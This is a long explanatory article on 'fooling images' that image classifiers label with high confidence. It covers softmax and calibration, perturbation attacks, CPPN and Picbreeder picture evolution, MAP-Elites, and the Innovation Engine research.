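# Adversarial images that resemble objects, and the evolved pictures that won an art award

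## Image classifiers, adversarial images and what "recognisable" means

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, includes a picture of alternating yellow and black bars that an image classifier labelled a school bus with more than 99% confidence. Slate's *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can’t Tell What’s in These Simple Pictures* (2015) pointed out that a person who does not know the label sees little more than the bars.

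The three researchers, two at the University of Wyoming and one at Cornell, used artificial evolution to produce the picture and many others, and a selection of the results won an award in a juried student exhibition. The pictures can therefore be judged in three separate ways: by the label a machine gives them, by what people see in them, and by whether a jury likes them. A picture can succeed in any one of these ways without succeeding in the other two. The machine's label needs the most explanation, because a figure like "99%" is easy to misread.

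### From pixels to a list of scores

A classifier is a neural network that takes an image and gives a score to each of a fixed list of object classes. The classifier behind the school bus image took in squares of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values per pixel, about 155,000 numbers in all, and put out 1,000 scores, one for each class. It could not describe the picture, and it had no way to indicate that the picture showed none of the thousand objects.

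Layers of simple arithmetic units sit between the input and the output, and each layer works on the results of the one before. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), describes the convolutional network, the dominant kind in image work at the time, as reusing the same weights across the image and picking up local information. A stripe or a corner therefore produces much the same response wherever it appears. Training sets the weights. The method, which Hsu (2025) outlines in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, compares the network's output with the desired output and uses the difference to adjust the weights, from the last layer back to the first.

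The desired outputs came from ImageNet. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived it in 2006 as a collection of photographs covering every noun in English. Her group gathered pictures from the web, sorted them with WordNet (a database of words and how they relate) and paid online workers to check them. By August 2014 the collection held 14.2 million images under 21,841 headings. Most papers that mention ImageNet refer to a smaller subset used for a yearly recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the subset's size as 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training photographs, with 732 to 1,300 per class. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) counted more than 76,000 citations of the original ImageNet paper.

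The labels are rarely wrong. Workers saw candidate photographs next to a definition of the class and marked those that contained the object, and several people voted on each photograph. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs by hand, they found 5 errors. But each photograph has only one label, however many objects it contains. The list of classes is also lopsided, with 120 breeds of dog. And every training photograph shows something on the list, so the network has no training examples for which the correct answer is "none of these".

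AlexNet made this approach famous. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with five convolutional layers and 60 million adjustable weights. Krizhevsky trained it in a bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two graphics cards. The contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a program's top five. By that measure, AlexNet's team had an error rate of 16.4% in 2012, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Nguyen and colleagues used a freely available near-copy of AlexNet. This network labelled some pictures of stripes with 99% confidence, but its first choice was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs.

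### How scores become confidence

The thousand raw scores can be any numbers, including negative ones. The network's last step, softmax, turns them into shares of 100%. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

share of a class = *e*^(its score) ÷ the sum of *e*^(score) over all classes

A toy classifier with three classes might give them scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each number by that total gives the classifier's confidence in each class, about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%.

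The shares depend only on the gaps between scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same shares as 2, 1 and 0, so a class can get 66.5% with a very low score if the other classes score lower still. As the gaps widen, the top share quickly approaches 100%. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 give the first class 99.3%. With a thousand classes, a lead of about 11.5 over the other 999, all tied, is enough for 99%.

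The classifier's shares across its thousand classes must sum to 100%, even when the image is a blank square or a photograph of something that is not in any of those classes.

Softmax forced the classifier to give the bars a label, but not to give that label 99%. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wrote that they would want a nearly even spread of shares for an image belonging to no class. With a thousand classes, that means about 0.1% each, which the formula permits. Real classifiers often put almost everything on one class instead, for reasons to do with how they behave on images very unlike real photographs.

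A classifier's confidence is not a measured chance of being right. A well-calibrated classifier would be correct on nine in ten of the images to which it gives 90% confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that modern networks were no longer well calibrated, although an older, simpler one was. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found most models slightly overconfident on images like their training data, and usually more overconfident as the images became less like it. Calibration has improved somewhat since then. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that vision transformers, a later design, are better calibrated than convolutional networks.

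The confidence score is informative on ordinary photographs. Nguyen and colleagues tested their classifier on 50,000 ImageNet photographs from outside the training set. Its median confidence was 86.7% when its first choice was correct and 33.7% when it was wrong. The yellow and black bars therefore scored higher than a typical photograph it classified correctly.

### Perturbed images and fooling images

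A year earlier, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had described a different way for a classifier to go wrong. The researchers took an image *x* that a network labelled correctly, chose a wrong target label *l*, and looked for the smallest change *r* that would make the network label *x* + *r* as *l*, with every pixel still inside the permitted range of brightness. Because an exact solution is hard to compute, they instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and a penalty for missing the target label.

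The method worked on every image tested. AlexNet classified all the altered images shown in the paper, which were picked at random, as "ostrich", and people could hardly tell them from the originals. The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on the usual scale of 256.

The networks failed because the changes were carefully chosen, not because they were large. In a test with handwritten digits, random noise made the images hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly, where guessing among ten digits would give 10%. Carefully chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced the figure to 0%. Some of the altered images also transferred, meaning that they misled networks other than the one used to make them. Between two small digit networks, the transfer rate was 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other, while larger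 random noise misled neither. These rates are modest, but they show that at least some of the images depend on more than a quirk of a single network.

A perturbed image is an ordinary image with a slight change that causes a classifier to mislabel it. Szegedy and colleagues called such images "adversarial examples". Goodfellow (2018) notes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that Battista Biggio and colleagues had published similar attacks a little earlier in 2013. The weakness persists, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

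Nguyen and colleagues gave the name "fooling images" to pictures like the striped one. These are entirely synthetic, and a classifier labels them with high confidence as objects that people do not see in them. When a classifier labels a perturbed photograph of a lion "library", it has missed a correct label that was on its list, whereas no label on the list is correct for the yellow and black bars. Yuan and colleagues class the unrecognisable image as a false positive and most perturbed images as false negatives. The difference matters when building a classifier that can reject inputs. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) treats perturbed images as the harder case, since a human observer can plainly see that a fooling image does not belong to the class.

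Anyone can verify a perturbed image by comparing it with the original, but verifying a fooling image requires an experiment to find out what people see in it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, observed that researchers had often asserted what people see in these images but had rarely tested it.

### From static to a chain-link fence

Synthetic images that classifiers label with high confidence vary in appearance, and much of the confusion about them comes from overlooking these differences.

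Some of the images look like television static, and the classifier labelled examples of them as a centipede, a cheetah and a peacock with over 99% confidence. Even these may not be completely featureless. Zhou and Firestone point out a small "object", often near the centre, that is visible on very close inspection.

Others are regular patterns of stripes, repeated shapes and clean bands of colour. These often contain some feature of the object named in the label. Nguyen and colleagues mention a "starfish" with the orange of the animal and the blue of water, a "baseball" with red stitching on white, and a "remote control" made of a grid of buttons. They thought that people would not come up with these names on their own, but that someone who knows the label can often begin to see where it came from.

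Being recognisable once labelled is a weaker property than it seems. After someone says "baseball", the stitching is obvious, but other words might have fitted as well. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) discuss a fluorescent orange curve that the classifier confidently labelled a volcano. They list a lighter, a missile and a table lamp as other classes with the same feature. Hearing "volcano" helps a viewer find a volcano in the curve, but hearing "table lamp" might have helped them find a lamp.

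A few of the pictures are recognisable without a label. Dujmović and colleagues say that an evolved image of a chain-link fence simply depicts a chain-link fence, and that nobody would call it uninterpretable. Yet Nguyen and colleagues had listed the chain-link fence among the images that become recognisable once the viewer knows the class. The two groups may have had different images in mind, as evolution made several for each class. Still, the discrepancy shows how hard it is to sort these pictures without testing viewers, especially for someone who has already read the caption.

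"Recognisable" without qualification should therefore mean that people can name the subject without being told. The classifier's task is still slightly different, because it must pick one of its thousand classes, whereas a person looking at the school bus picture can correctly answer "yellow and black bars". This difference explains some of the apparent gap between human and machine vision, though it is hard to say how much.

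### Why "adversarial" is a loose word

The literature calls nearly all of these images adversarial. Goodfellow, who coined "adversarial examples" while co-writing the 2013 paper, says that the term has no standard definition and that its use has changed. It first referred to clean images with small changes, but he now prefers to apply it to any input that an attacker has designed to make a model make a mistake. As an example, he photographed an apple in a mesh bag with his phone because the odd setting might confuse a classifier, and the classifier tagged the photograph only as "material".

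Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt the same definition and conclude that an example is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, whatever the image itself is like. They sort attackers by what they are free to do, from making undetectable changes, to making changes that preserve the content, to supplying any input at all. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues call small perturbation "a fundamental premise" of adversarial examples, but in the same survey they also count unrecognisable images as adversarial.

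The striped picture does not fit neatly under either meaning. It was not made by slightly changing another image. Nguyen and colleagues write that they had hoped to make recognisable images, not unrecognisable ones. The record is a little mixed, because their methods section also describes a test for false positives, and according to Slate they were looking for false positives from the start. But they were not attacking anyone's system, though they warned that somebody could use such images to get past a security camera. Under Gilmer and colleagues' definition, the picture would be adversarial if used that way, but not if hung in a museum. If the classifier and people looking at the chain-link fence picture both call it a chain-link fence, there has been no mistake, and the picture is neither adversarial nor a fooling image.

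## How a small pattern-producing network draws a picture

Nguyen and colleagues evolved the static and the stripes in much the same way. A program made random changes to pictures and kept the ones the classifier scored highest. The two kinds look so different mainly because the program stored them differently, and how a picture is stored determines what a random change does to it.

A direct encoding stores a picture as separate numbers for each pixel. The researchers used three per pixel, for hue, saturation and brightness, on a grid of 256 by 256 pixels, which makes 196,608 numbers. Every number began as a random value between 0 and 255, so the first pictures were noise. In each mutation, every number had a 10% chance of changing, and that chance halved every 1,000 generations. Early mutations therefore changed about 20,000 numbers scattered over the picture, with no link between neighbouring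 pixels.

With a direct encoding, thousands of numbers would have to drift towards yellow separately for a yellow bar to appear. The encoding can hold a photograph of a school bus as easily as it holds noise, but a random search is very unlikely to find the photograph. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) cite McCormack's calculation that the number of possible pictures of 500 by 400 pixels has more than 1.4 million digits. When they picked each pixel's colour at random, the results had no visible structure.

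### Position in, colour out

A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, is a small network that computes a pixel's colour from its position. It stores no pixels, so a program draws the picture by running the same network once for every pixel. As Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2016) explain in *Convolution by Evolution*, the network computes each pixel independently. Neighbouring pixels look alike only because the network applies the same formula to nearly identical positions.

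Each node in the network multiplies its inputs by the weights of their connections, adds the results and passes the sum through a function. Nguyen and colleagues allowed four functions: the sine wave, the Gaussian (a bell curve), the sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into a fixed range) and the linear function.

A CPPN small enough to work through by hand might draw a grey picture, with *x* running from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and *y* from −1 at the bottom to 1 at the top:

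brightness = sigmoid(2·exp(−(3*x*)²) + 2·sin(6π*y*))

Here sigmoid(*s*) means 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*s*)), and brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. One node takes 3*x* and applies the Gaussian, another takes 6π*y* and applies the sine, and the output node doubles both results, adds them and applies the sigmoid. Four positions give:

| *x* | *y* | Gaussian part | Sine part | Sum | Brightness |
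|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/12 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1/12 | 0.0002 | 2 | 2.0002 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.0002 | −2 | −1.9998 | 0.12 |

The left half of the picture mirrors the right because *x* enters the formula only as a square. The sine produces the stripes. It repeats every time *y* rises by a third, so the picture has six light bands and six dark ones. The Gaussian adds light along the vertical centre line and almost none at the edges. The resulting picture, described by four weights, looks like a pale column in front of horizontal stripes.

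Changing one of those weights from 6π to 12π makes twelve light bands instead of six. The brightness at the four positions becomes 0.88, 0.88, 0.50 and 0.50, and nearly all the other pixels change too, whereas a single change in a direct encoding would have altered one pixel. The picture still has regular stripes, a column and mirror symmetry.

A new connection can break the symmetry. If it feeds *y* into the Gaussian node along with *x*, the node computes exp(−(3*x* + *y*)²) and the column leans to one side.

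Compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs) were inspired by how embryos develop. In *Exploiting Regularity Without Development* (2006), Stanley pointed out that a chemical concentration that peaks along a body's midline and falls off equally on both sides lets left and right develop alike, and that a concentration that repeats can mark out an insect's segments. A CPPN imitates these patterns with a Gaussian or sine function, without simulating growth. Stanley also fed a network repeating waves together with each pixel's distance from the centre, which does not repeat. The network drew rows of motifs that were similar but slightly different, like fingers on a hand.

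With enough nodes, a CPPN can represent any picture, so in principle neither encoding rules any out, but the two differ in which pictures they produce easily. A CPPN easily produces designs, but not pictures of objects. Secretan and colleagues published pictures from CPPNs evolved with randomly chosen parents, and these had obvious structure but resembled nothing familiar.

### Networks that start small

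Nguyen and colleagues let evolution decide how many nodes a CPPN should have instead of choosing the number themselves, using the approach of an algorithm called NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies). Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced NEAT in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* in 2002, where they tested it on networks that had to keep a pole balanced.

Evolution begins with inputs connected directly to outputs, with no hidden nodes between them. With a sigmoid at the output, such a CPPN can draw only a smooth ramp from dark to light. Mutations then adjust weights, add connections or insert nodes, and each new node gets a randomly chosen function. The column and stripes above would need two such nodes, a Gaussian and a sine. Because a small network has few weights to tune, evolution can find a simple layout early and add detail later.

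NEAT was built to handle two problems that arise when networks grow. The first is that two parent networks may contain the same three parts in a different order, and crossing A-B-C with C-B-A can produce C-B-C, which lacks A. NEAT therefore gives every new part a serial number when it first appears and uses the numbers to line up the parents. The second problem is that a new node usually makes a network worse until its weights have adjusted. NEAT groups similar networks and makes them compete mainly within their group, so a promising new network has a few generations to improve.

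Stanley tried the method on pictures by choosing the parents himself. Many pictures in the random starting populations lacked mirror symmetry, but he obtained it within three generations in all 20 runs. Because he was looking for it, the result shows how quickly a person can find symmetry with CPPNs, but gives little evidence of how often it would appear unaided. He then bred a picture of a spaceship, whose network grew from four hidden nodes to nine. Along the way, the ship gained tail fins that fitted the symmetry of its ancestors.

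### Breeding pictures by eye

People were breeding pictures before CPPNs existed. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins described a program that drew branching figures called biomorphs and let the user choose which ones would reproduce. Sims applied the method to colour images in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (1991), crediting Dawkins and the computer sculptures of William Latham and Stephen Todd.

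Sims stored each picture as a formula that computes a colour from a pixel's *x* and *y*, much as a CPPN does. His program displayed a few dozen mutated formulas as pictures, the user picked one or two, and the cycle repeated. It often took at least 10 to 40 generations for anything interesting to appear. One of his simplest formulas, the absolute value of *x*, produces a picture with mirror symmetry. Users generally gave up trying to understand why a formula produced the picture it did. *Genetic Images* (1993) describes an installation where visitors chose the surviving pictures by where they stood.

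Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007, combined this kind of breeding with CPPNs and a version of NEAT. A user saw 15 pictures, selected one or more as parents and got 15 offspring. Users could publish any result they liked, and others could continue breeding from it.

That last feature mattered because people get tired, usually after 10 to 20 generations, according to Secretan and colleagues. The average published picture on Picbreeder had evolved over about 151 generations, only about 20 of them in its final breeder's own session. By August 2010 the site had more than 7,500 published pictures, over 2,500 of them from a single enthusiast. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that after seven years the site had almost 10,000 pictures and more than 1,000 users.

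Many of the pictures look like real things, including faces, fish, birds, landscapes, a skull, a butterfly and an apple. The networks that drew them had about 50 nodes on average. Secretan and colleagues concede that earlier systems such as Sims's had already produced images as attractive or more so. Sims's functions included blurs, fractals and noise, which tilt the search towards appealing textures, and Picbreeder left such functions out. Secretan's group thought it unusual that so many of the pictures were recognisable. Complexity had little relation to popularity, with a correlation of only 0.12 between a picture's rating and the number of nodes in its network (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

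Nguyen and colleagues used Picbreeder pictures as an "existence proof" that evolution with CPPNs can produce images that both people and classifiers recognise. They gave a selection to their ImageNet classifier, and its top label was often related to the name the breeder had chosen. The names are weak evidence of what a stranger would see without a caption. But the classifier had no access to them, so the agreement is some evidence that the pictures are recognisable.

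When a classifier picks the parents, evolution can produce fooling images such as yellow and black bars. The proof shows that CPPNs can draw better pictures, so a limit on what they can draw doesn't explain the bars. But an automatic search won't necessarily find a good picture just because one exists.

In *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, Dean and Cheney tested how hard the search is without people guiding it. They used NEAT to evolve CPPNs that would copy five target pictures. Four of these came from Picbreeder, so a CPPN could certainly draw them. When the program selected for a pixel-by-pixel match, it got stuck early and produced simple, blurry shapes. Replacing that measure with one closer to human judgements of similarity gave a score of 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match. Fine-tuning the weights of every new network by gradient descent, the error-reducing method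 used to train classifiers, raised the score to 0.62. Adding wave patterns to the inputs as well raised it to 0.71, though the waves alone did not help.

Dean and Cheney's explanation is that the ancestors of a good picture often look nothing like it. A program that selects for resemblance to a skull will discard an ancestor that does not yet look like one, whereas a Picbreeder user may keep it because it looks interesting. Their results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not include human breeders working towards the same targets.

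### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examined whether the way people bred these pictures also affected the networks' internal structure. They took three Picbreeder networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and made a second network for each that draws the same picture. The team had a stake in the material, since its four members include Stanley, who invented CPPNs, and Clune, who worked on the fooling images.

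They first rearranged each evolved network into regular layers without changing what it computes. Then they replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to give the right colour at each position in a 256 by 256 grid. The rearrangement was necessary because training stalled in all three attempts on the skull's original, irregular wiring. Training the layered version worked, and the copy of the skull is effectively identical to the original.

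A CPPN is unusually easy to inspect because every hidden node produces one number for each position, so its output across all positions is a picture. In the Picbreeder skull, these pictures become symmetric in the early layers and stay that way, and separate nodes correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, they are an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the skull do not match until the final layer.

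The researchers also varied single weights to see how the pictures changed. In the Picbreeder skull, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the evolved apple, one weight only swings the stem. In the trained copies, varying a single weight mostly smears or breaks the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' internal organization a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles the two sides of the skull separately when one mechanism could serve both, and entangled because it mixes features that should vary independently.

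The researchers tested whether the trained network might be just as orderly when viewed through combinations of nodes instead of single nodes. A standard way of recombining the nodes made the skull's inner pictures only slightly tidier. Varying weights in random combinations gave the same contrast as before. Training ordinary networks that use one simple function throughout also gave this contrast, which suggests that the unusual mixture of sines and Gaussians did not cause it.

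The contrast is striking, but it comes from only three pictures, and the researchers judged tidiness largely by eye. They chose the printed examples of varied weights to show both kinds of network at their best, and published the full set so that others could check it.

The experiment also cannot isolate the cause. Picbreeder's networks started small, changed by mutation and were bred by people with no fixed goal, while the copies had a fixed size and were trained by gradient descent towards a single target. Kumar and colleagues favour the lack of a fixed goal as the explanation. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before there was any skull, and later generations inherited it. They also cite an earlier study in which NEAT, given Picbreeder pictures as explicit targets, produced more bloated networks than the originals. That would mean gradient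 descent is not the only cause. Training on a single skull also does little to make a network separate the mouth from the rest. The team did not train a network on many skulls to see whether the disorder goes away.

The researchers' larger worry is that language models might have the same internal disorder behind their good answers. The evidence is suggestive at best. GPT-3, for example, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly all three times but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. GPT-4 handled both, but the researchers acknowledge that its better answers don't show whether its inner workings are any less disordered.

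The networks in the skull experiment all draw pictures rather than classify them, and people bred the three originals. Kumar and colleagues did not examine the insides of any CPPN that evolved with a classifier choosing the parents, so the network that drew the yellow and black bars could be as orderly as the skull network or as disorganized as its copy.

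## How evolution bred pictures for a thousand object classes

On Picbreeder, people chose by eye which pictures to breed. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the people with a classifier and bred pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in the same run. They used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best image found so far for each class and breeds new images from the whole collection.

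In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) use robots to explain the algorithm. To learn how size affects speed, a user divides robots into cells by height and weight, and the program looks for the fastest robot in each cell. These fastest robots are the "elites" in the algorithm's name, and together they form the archive. For pictures, each cell is an object class, and the classifier's confidence replaces speed.

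### The algorithm and a worked example

With AlexNet as the judge, the algorithm has six steps:

1. Make some random pictures, show them to AlexNet and store the highest-scoring picture for each class as that class's champion.
2. Pick one champion at random and copy it.
3. Mutate the copy, by changing some of its pixel values (direct encoding) or the small network that draws it (CPPN).
4. Show the new picture to AlexNet, which returns a confidence for each of the 1,000 classes.
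5. Compare each confidence with the record for that class. Wherever the new picture scores higher, it becomes the champion. If it beats no record, discard it.
6. Go back to step 2.

The evolved pictures were slightly larger than AlexNet's input size, so the program cropped the centre and four corners of each, added mirror images of all five crops, and averaged AlexNet's outputs for the ten. A pattern that worked only in one exact position would have raised the average only slightly.

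Step 5 differs from the robot version. A robot has one height and one weight, so it competes for one cell, but a picture gets a confidence in every class, so it can compete for all 1,000 and win several at once. Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2026) tried both rules in *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation*, where they used MAP-Elites to evolve sounds for a classifier with 521 classes. The first sound filled all 521 classes when sounds could win any class, but evolution filled only 57.4% of them when each sound could win just the class in which it scored highest.

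A toy example with three classes shows how the archive changes. The confidences are invented, but they sum to 100% for each picture, as softmax outputs do.

| Round | Parent | New picture | School bus | Bagel | Starfish | Champions afterwards (bus, bagel, starfish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | A | 40% | 35% | 25% | A, A, A |
| 1 | A | B | 70% | 10% | 20% | B, A, A |
| 2 | B | C | 20% | 65% | 15% | B, C, A |
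| 3 | C | D | 5% | 55% | 40% | B, C, D |

Picture A is random. It has no rivals yet, so it becomes the champion of all three classes.

In round 1, the program mutates a copy of A into B, which has stripes. B scores 70% for school bus and A scores 40%, so B replaces A in that class. A remains in the other two.

Round 2 starts from B, and the mutation bends the stripes into rings. The new picture, C, scores much lower than B as a school bus, but its 65% for bagel beats A's 35%, so a line of pictures that had been improving as school buses has moved to another class.

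In round 3, bulging C's rings outwards produces D. D doesn't beat C as a bagel, but its 40% for starfish beats A's 25%. D becomes the starfish champion even though the classifier still scores it highest as a bagel, because a champion only has to beat the earlier pictures' scores for its class.

A program that evolved pictures only for the bagel class would have thrown B away, because B scored 10% as a bagel and A scored 35%. It could not then have bred C from B, though it might have found a good bagel another way. MAP-Elites also saves computing time, because AlexNet produces all 1,000 confidences at once and each new picture needs only one test to be considered for every class.

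### The results for digits and objects

Before turning to ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues evolved pictures for LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits. LeNet had learned from the MNIST collection's 60,000 training images and mislabelled fewer than 1% of test digits. The researchers tried both encodings on each classifier. In the results table, a generation is one batch of new pictures, and the last column gives the confidence each class would get if the classifier spread its confidence evenly across all classes.

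| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (10 digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% | 10% |
| LeNet (10 digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% | 10% |
| AlexNet (1,000 classes) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet (1,000 classes) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% | 0.1% |

With the direct encoding, every run produced pictures with 99.99% confidence for all ten digits in fewer than 50 generations, and the pictures looked like static. CPPN pictures reached the same confidence after only a few generations. They contained more strokes, and some matched features of the digits. Pictures for "1" tended to have vertical bars, and pictures for "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The patterns for "3" and "8" often resembled each other, perhaps because a 3 joined to its mirror image makes an 8. Still, people would not have recognized the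 pictures as digits.

The researchers suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because it had trained on so few images. AlexNet had trained on about twenty times as many, and at first it seemed harder to fool. Static reached 99% confidence or more for only 45 of the 1,000 classes, and the median confidence was still 21.59% after 20,000 generations.

The size of the training collection is a poor explanation for that low median, because CPPN pictures reached a median confidence of 88.11% from the same classifier in a quarter as many generations. Many exceeded 99.99%. A direct encoding could have stored those pictures, but randomly changing individual pixels mostly failed to find them.

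A typical CPPN champion scored slightly higher than a typical correctly classified photograph (86.7%) and well above the median for all the test photographs, right or wrong (60.3%). The comparison is a bit uneven, because evolution selected each champion over many generations for its high score, while nobody had picked the photographs for theirs. But with scores this high, ignoring AlexNet's less confident answers would not have kept the evolved pictures out.

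### Why dogs and cats were difficult

CPPN pictures scored poorly in one stretch of 130 neighbouring classes, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as dogs and cats. They suggest two explanations, which could both be true.

The first explanation is that AlexNet may have devoted more of its units to dogs and cats than to other subjects, because ImageNet has so many classes of them. A single breed had no more photographs than other classes, but dogs and cats together had a great many. AlexNet may therefore have overfitted less on them, meaning it relied less on accidental details of its training photographs. If so, larger training collections would make classifiers harder to fool.

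The second explanation is that softmax divides 100% among the classes, so a picture that suits a Japanese spaniel and a Blenheim spaniel equally well can get at most 50% for either. If ten breeds tie, none can get more than 10%. To score highly, a picture needs something that one breed has and related breeds lack, which is much harder to evolve than something doglike. If this is right, a longer list of similar classes would make the network harder to fool.

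Adding up a picture's confidences for all the dog breeds would help tell the explanations apart. A high total would mean that evolution had produced a picture that the classifier treated as a dog but could not assign to one breed. Nguyen and colleagues did not report such totals.

Lehman, Risi and Clune ran into the same problem in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, where they evolved three-dimensional objects with a different classifier. To fix it, they added broader classes to the archive and scored each one by summing the confidences of the narrower classes inside it. Evolution could then keep an object that looked like some sort of dog and later refine it into a particular breed. This fix makes most sense if the second explanation is at least partly right.

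Dogs did not defeat evolution entirely. Nguyen and colleagues show a set of similar-looking pictures that scored highly for three small, fluffy breeds.

### Hopes for recognisable pictures

Given the Picbreeder results, Nguyen and colleagues had reasonably hoped for recognisable pictures, but they mostly got pictures that people would not identify. The program selected only for confidence, and a picture can score high confidence if it contains a discriminative feature, one that separates a class from the others, even without the rest of the object.

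The experiment could have failed in other ways. Evolution might have got stuck before finding any pictures that the network classified with confidence, or unrecognisable pictures might have scored low in every class. Evolution might also have produced nearly the same picture a thousand times, which Szegedy and colleagues' perturbed images had made plausible.

Instead, the pictures varied widely. Those that the researchers selected to show this variety had a mean confidence of 99.12%. Within a run, related classes often had related pictures, much as C descended from B in the toy example. For instance, the champions for three kinds of lizard looked alike. A second run produced a different design for the same three lizards, so more than one design could score highly in those classes.

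A minority of the pictures did resemble their subjects. The researchers printed some of them beside training photographs from the same class and listed others:

- chain-link fence
- computer keyboard
- digital clock
- bagel
- strawberry
- ski mask
- spotlight
- monarch butterfly

Several of these things are regular, as CPPN pictures tend to be. A fence repeats one shape, a keyboard is a grid, a bagel is a ring and a butterfly has two matching halves. But how well an object suited the encoding can't fully explain where evolution succeeded, because a remote control is just as regular, and the researchers did not assume people would be able to name the evolved one.

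The size of this minority is unknown. Nguyen and colleagues did not count these pictures or ask viewers to name them. They claimed only that the pictures were recognisable once labelled.

### The Innovation Engine

In 2015, the same three researchers presented this way of breeding pictures more optimistically in a companion paper, which they expanded for a journal in 2016. It proposed an "Innovation Engine" that would keep producing interesting new things in any field. The paper won the best paper award at an evolutionary computation conference in Madrid, according to Vice's *How Automating Evolution Could Give Machines Imaginations*.

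The proposal built on Novelty Search, an algorithm that ignores performance and rewards whatever differs from what came before. Mouret and Clune explain that the user has to define how to measure the difference, and that the method works poorly when there are very many ways to differ. This is especially a problem for pictures. Two frames of television static differ at almost every pixel, so a program that compared pixels could produce static forever and count every frame as new.

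The Innovation Engine uses a neural network to judge novelty instead. A network that can tell a church from a mosque responds to a difference that matters to people, but it often responds in much the same way to two different frames of static. Clune described the evolutionary algorithm to Vice as an artist working with a judge, the network. The network can make mistakes, as the static "cheetah" had shown.

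In the long-term plan, the network would have no labelled examples. It would learn to sort whatever the engine had made so far, and the engine would then try to make something of a new kind, according to a page from the University of Oslo (2024). The researchers built a much simpler version that combined MAP-Elites with a classifier already trained on ImageNet, which is essentially the method behind the fooling images. According to *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017), the basic version fixes its classes in advance, so its success depends on that choice. With ImageNet's list, the engine could only look for better pictures for the same 1,000 classes.

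Descriptions of the pictures became more generous too. Lehman and colleagues, including Clune, wrote that many of them resembled creative depictions of real objects, whereas the fooling paper had emphasised how many were unrecognisable. Both can be true of a collection of thousands, and neither statement includes a count. Vice went further, crediting the system with immediately recognisable images "like a skull and a butterfly". ImageNet's 1,000 classes include several butterflies but no skull, so the article may have mixed in pictures that people had bred on Picbreeder.

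### Whether it helps to evolve all the classes together

The 2015 paper also measured how often a line of pictures moved between classes. It counted a "goal switch" whenever a class's new champion was the offspring of another class's champion, as C and D were in the toy example. According to the University of Oslo page, 17.9% of new champions in the image experiments were goal switches. In the university's own work on sounds, the share was 63.2%. An average class there had 34.3 new champions during a run, and 21.7 of them were goal switches.

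Both figures need to be compared with chance. The program picked parents at random from 1,000 classes, so if each class had a different champion and all parents were equally good, 99.9% of new champions would come from another class. Only 17.9% of new picture champions did, so a class's own champion was clearly its best single source of improvements, as one would expect. Surprisingly, the other classes still supplied more than one improvement in six. The gap between pictures and sounds is harder to interpret, because the sound experiments used a different classifier and favoured parents whose offspring had recently set records.

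Showing that goal switching helps, and not just that it happens often, requires comparing MAP-Elites with a search that works on each class separately. Reports of such comparisons don't quite agree. Mouret and Clune write that the 2015 paper made this comparison and found that MAP-Elites did better in each class. But Nguyen and colleagues had written in the fooling paper, without showing the data, that evolving one target at a time didn't affect their results. They may have meant only that both methods produced unrecognisable pictures that the network classified with confidence.

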